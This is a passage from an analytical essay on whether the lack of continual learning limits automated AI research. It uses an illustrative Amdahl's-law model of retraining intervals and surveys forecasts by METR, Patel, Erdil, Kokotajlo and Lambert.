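Research is a harder case, because a new model can read its predecessor's notes or developers can train it on them, and the two methods may not work equally well. Reading is enough for the phone agent, whose notes contain new facts and rules in familiar terms. Byrnes's argument implies that only training would work for a field full of new concepts.

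Training on the notes also has difficulties. Supporters of retrieval like that it keeps a company's private information out of the weights, but a company that founded a new field in secret would have to train its own model on the notes. A few months of notes may also be too little text, since teaching even single facts took many varied examples in the study by O'Neill and colleagues. The old model could write the missing examples and exercises, but only if it understood the new concepts well enough. Its best chance might be while the original experiments are still in its context window.

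If developers trained a new model on the notes every day, and this worked, the result would be hard to distinguish from continual learning in Byrnes's sense. Forecasts of automated research therefore depend heavily on the retraining interval, the time between one model and the next one with newer knowledge in its weights.

### How a small share of the work limits the speedup

A simple model shows why the interval matters. It is only an illustration, and its numbers are assumptions, not estimates. Suppose AI does all work that uses known concepts 20 times faster than people used to, and people do the rest at their old pace. Let x be the share of work that needs concepts newer than the AI's weights. Work that used to take one month now takes x + (1 − x)/20 months, so the overall speedup is

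S = 1 / (x + (1 − x)/20)

| Share that needs newer concepts | Overall speedup | Speedup if AI's part took no time |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 14 | 50 |
| 10% | 7 | 10 |
| 30% | 3 | 3.3 |

Computer scientists call this relationship Amdahl's law. When AI can't do 10% of the work, people spend 0.1 months on that part and AI spends 0.045 months on the rest, so people account for more than two thirds of the time. Speeding up the AI further would help much less than reducing the share of work it can't do.

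### Why faster research makes weights stale sooner

The share isn't fixed, because it grows as a field moves beyond what the model learned in training. Suppose that at the old pace of research, each month adds another 0.5% of work that needs newer concepts. If research runs S times faster, one calendar month brings S months' worth of new concepts. When the weights are on average L months out of date, the share is

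x = 0.005 · S · L

If each new model starts fully up to date, the average lag is half the retraining interval. Faster research raises x, and a higher x slows research down, so the two equations have to be solved together, which gives the following results.

| Retraining interval | Average lag | Share that needs newer concepts | Overall speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 0.5 months | 3% | 12.5 |
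| 4 months | 2 months | 8% | 8 |
| 12 months | 6 months | 15% | 5 |

With yearly retraining and a six-month lag, research would settle at a speedup of about five. If new concepts kept appearing at the old pace, the lag would put only 3% of the work out of the AI's reach (6 · 0.5%), and the speedup would be almost 13. But at that speed, six months of research would produce more than six years' worth of new concepts at the old pace. The AI couldn't do the work that used them, so research would slow down.

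Making the AI ten times faster would also raise the overall speedup by much less than ten times. If the AI did its part 200 times faster than people instead of 20, the speedup would rise from 5.1 to 5.7 with yearly retraining and from 12.5 to 19 with monthly retraining. In this model, a laboratory that retrains once a year would gain much more from retraining monthly than from making its AI ten times faster.

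### What the illustration leaves out

The model assumes that new weights are up to date on the day of release. In practice, developers need time to train and test new weights after collecting the training text. If that took three months, the speedup would fall from 12.5 to 6.4 with monthly retraining, and from 8 to 5.5 with retraining every four months. The model also treats retraining as free and assumes that it teaches every new concept, even one that appears in only a few documents.

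The assumption about people may also be too optimistic. If research ran 12 times faster, people would have to learn 12 times as many new concepts each year to keep up. Many would fall behind, and then nobody could do the remaining work at the old pace.

Other omissions make the model too pessimistic. AI with the right documents could probably help people work with unfamiliar concepts, even if it couldn't handle them alone. If it doubled people's speed on that work, the overall speedup at a 10% share would rise from 7 to about 10.5. A laboratory could also postpone tasks that need new concepts until the next model arrives, and do other useful work in the meantime.

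The model also leaves out every other limit on research, such as scarce computing power, slow experiments and the time people need to check results. These limits probably matter more at the moment. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, spent 11 weeks studying how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company now improves its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR tentatively attributes about 80% of this acceleration to AI. The estimated speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the benchmark analysis, and falls to 1.4 times when the analysis includes models from other laboratories.

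In the illustration, the speedup is two only if about 47% of the work is out of AI's reach. Nearly half of AI research is unlikely to need concepts newer than the model's weights, since none of the best solutions in *TasteVal* contained an invention. A shortage of new concepts may start to slow AI research only after companies have removed other limits. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, and much of the remaining evidence concerns tasks with clear answers.

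### How published forecasting models treat learning

AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) forecasts when AI will reach milestones such as "Automated Coder" (the full automation of coding) and superintelligence (AI much better than the best people at virtually all cognitive tasks). Between these, it covers the automation of "research taste", the judgement of which ideas and experiments are worth pursuing. The December 2025 version predicts full coding automation about three to five years later than the group's previous model, largely because it assumes a smaller speedup from AI before that point.

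METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) uses fewer assumptions. It criticizes the AI Futures Model because changing one parameter, which concerns how quickly AI becomes able to do longer tasks, can move the predicted arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. The simpler model treats research taste and software engineering as a single skill, so it doesn't show which kind of work would be left when AI does 99%. The last 1% would hardly matter if it were paperwork, but if it were the invention of new frameworks, people might still be responsible for the most important steps.

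These milestones are defined by what AI can do, regardless of how it learns. Continual learning can still affect such forecasts indirectly, because they rely on measured progress that came almost entirely from models whose weights stay fixed during use. Extending the trend assumes either that fixed weights will remain sufficient or that a better learning method will arrive in time. Byrnes would expect the trend to continue for work that uses known concepts and to fail for work that needs new ones, but a single trend line can't show both. A forecaster could test how much fixed weights matter by adding the age of the weights as a separate variable, as in the illustration above.

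### Why Patel changed position

Patel used to give the lack of continual learning as a main reason to expect a long wait for general AI. The Dwarkesh Podcast site lists a June 2025 essay on why general AI isn't "right around the corner", subtitled "Continual learning is a huge bottleneck". Six months later, in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) argued that training models separately on skills like using a web browser or Excel would make little sense if laboratories were close to an AI that learned as people do.

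In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (13 November 2026), Patel expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in the year, Patel would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away.

The philosopher Toby Ord, in an essay Patel quotes, finds very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or discover profound new fields. Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without these abilities. He thinks they matter less in AI research than in mathematics, because mathematicians want to understand their subject, while AI companies mainly want methods that work. Deep learning has also needed little new theory over the past decade and a half.

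Patel also had evidence from inside the companies. At OpenAI, the 10% of researchers who used AI most went from using about $1,000 of coding agents a day at the start of the summer to more than $7,000 by the end of August. Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" more than 26% of its AI research and development work, up from less than 1% in February. These figures measure how much the companies rely on AI, but not how much it speeds up their research.

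Patel argues that AI research needs few new concepts and gives the example of the transformer, introduced in 2017. Researchers already knew about attention, and Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, thinks someone could have invented the transformer two years earlier. A system good at connecting known ideas might have done so. But attention was only about three years old in 2017, so a model whose training text ended in 2013 would have lacked one of the ideas it had to combine. Even research that only combines existing concepts may therefore depend on recent ones.

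Patel and Jerry Han, a Princeton student, studied training methods from 2019 to 2026 and found that better data explained more of the progress than better network designs. According to Patel's *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), the data improved mainly because researchers found better ways to filter text and to generate artificial text. AI agents can already test both kinds of methods quickly.

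Patel still thinks models lack basic learning abilities, and says that OpenAI's GPT-6 can solve a Millennium Prize problem but can't do a video editor's job. But Patel now believes that narrow progress in AI research can come first and produce more general systems. Patel imagines a single year with as much progress as the roughly six years between GPT-3 and GPT-6. In the illustration above, a sixfold speedup is possible only if no more than about 12% of the work needs concepts newer than the model's weights.

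One critic, Cindy Wu, objects that improving a score requires first defining a good one, and that defining it is most of the work of building general AI. Patel answers that researchers already have good measures, such as how well a model predicts text it has never seen, or how fast it masters an unfamiliar video game. Patel also suggests measuring how quickly an AI trained only on texts up to 1700 could work out general relativity, which would be a much harder version of Hassabis's test.

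In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, AI researcher Nathan Lambert (2026) predicts that models will become superhuman engineers within a few years, but doubts that this will lead to general superintelligence. Lambert expects experiments to become much easier without the nature of the models changing, and thinks good ideas will become more valuable than good execution. In the terms of the illustration, Lambert expects the AI's part to speed up a lot while the supply of ideas remains a limit.

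### Erdil and Kokotajlo

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects a longer wait, with a median estimate of 2040 for full automation. Patel interviewed Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project on 27 November in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). In a 2025 interview with Patel, Erdil had expected general AI to take about another three decades, though the two estimates may not refer to the same milestone.

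Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree mostly about a "software-only singularity", in which AI improves AI research without more computing power or new real-world data. Each improvement makes the next one easier, and the process continues through many orders of magnitude. It might produce ten years of progress in six months. Erdil thinks the evidence for this is too weak and gives it a 10% to 20% chance in the next three years. Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50% and considers it slightly more likely than not that AI research will be fully automated in 2027.

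Erdil's main reason concerns computing and data more than concepts, so it would apply even to an AI that could learn any framework from a textbook. Kokotajlo expects weaknesses such as models' need for huge amounts of data to disappear soon after AI research is automated. On his view, better learning would result from automation rather than be required for it.

Ten years of progress in six months would be a 20-fold speedup. In the illustration, research reaches that speed only if none of it needs concepts newer than the model's weights. Even a small amount of work AI can't do therefore matters much more for a forecast of an explosion than for a forecast of twofold acceleration. Kokotajlo could still be right if AI becomes much more than 20 times faster than people or learns to handle new concepts along the way.

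### Which fields would come early or late

The four views suggest different orders in which AI would automate research.

| What has to come first | Fields automated early | Fields automated late |
|---|---|---|
| New learning methods | Fields with settled, well-documented concepts | Fields whose basic concepts are changing, or that nobody has founded yet |
| Longer context | Fields with complete written records, such as software | Fields that rely on unrecorded experience, such as some laboratory work |
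| Notes and regular new models | Fields that change little between one model and the next | Fast-changing fields, and private work that developers can't use for training |
| Neither new learning methods nor longer context, for AI research | AI research | Most other fields, until AI research produces better learners |

On all four views, much of mathematics would be automated fairly early, because its concepts are old, written down and easy to check. Parts of biology might be too, since the agents in Wainrib's study used familiar concepts to find genes, although having agents choose the experiments would not make cells grow faster.

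AI research is harder to place. It is well documented inside the companies, which would suit long context, but it changes quickly, so a model that relies on notes would soon be out of date. However, AI companies can retrain their models more often than anyone else and can include text about their own recent work. A university group in a fast-changing field would have to wait for a company to train a new model on the group's papers.

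On Byrnes's view, quantum gravity, the attempt to combine quantum mechanics with general relativity, is plausibly a field that AI would automate late, because physicists may need a new framework. But number theorists expected to need new concepts to prove the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, and AI proved it without them. A list of fields that will be automated late could be wrong in the same way if it is based on experts' expectations.

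### What to watch for

The clearest evidence for Byrnes's view would be a strong historical model that failed with the founding papers of quantum mechanics in its context window but succeeded after training on them. Companies could look for the same effect in their ordinary releases by giving an old and a new model the same recent papers, then testing both on older topics and on topics that arose between their training cutoffs. Suppose the new model scored 10 percentage points higher than the old one on the older topics and 35 points higher on the recent ones. General improvement would explain 10 of those 35 points, and the newer knowledge in its weights would probably explain the other 25.

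Amodei's view would gain support if a model with a much longer context window kept improving at the same research job for six months, without retraining, and ended up as good as a person with similar experience. The test should include a job that requires new concepts, because otherwise the model could succeed just by holding more facts in context.

To test how well notes pass on what an agent has learned, a laboratory could stop an agent several months into a research project and give its notes to a fresh copy of the same model. If the copy soon worked as well as the original, which had much of the recent work in its context window, the notes would have done this well. If the copy could look up every result but kept misusing terms the original had coined, the laboratory could train another copy on the notes and see whether that helped.

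If AI research can be automated first, as some predict, companies' research should speed up well beyond today's factor of about two, even while their models still fail tests with unfamiliar frameworks. It would count against this view if coding and experiments kept getting faster but the models' rate of improvement stopped rising, which Lambert's argument suggests might happen. Companies could check which concepts their most useful recent advances required, and how old those concepts were when the work began. That would replace the illustration's 0.5% per month with a measured figure, at least for AI research.
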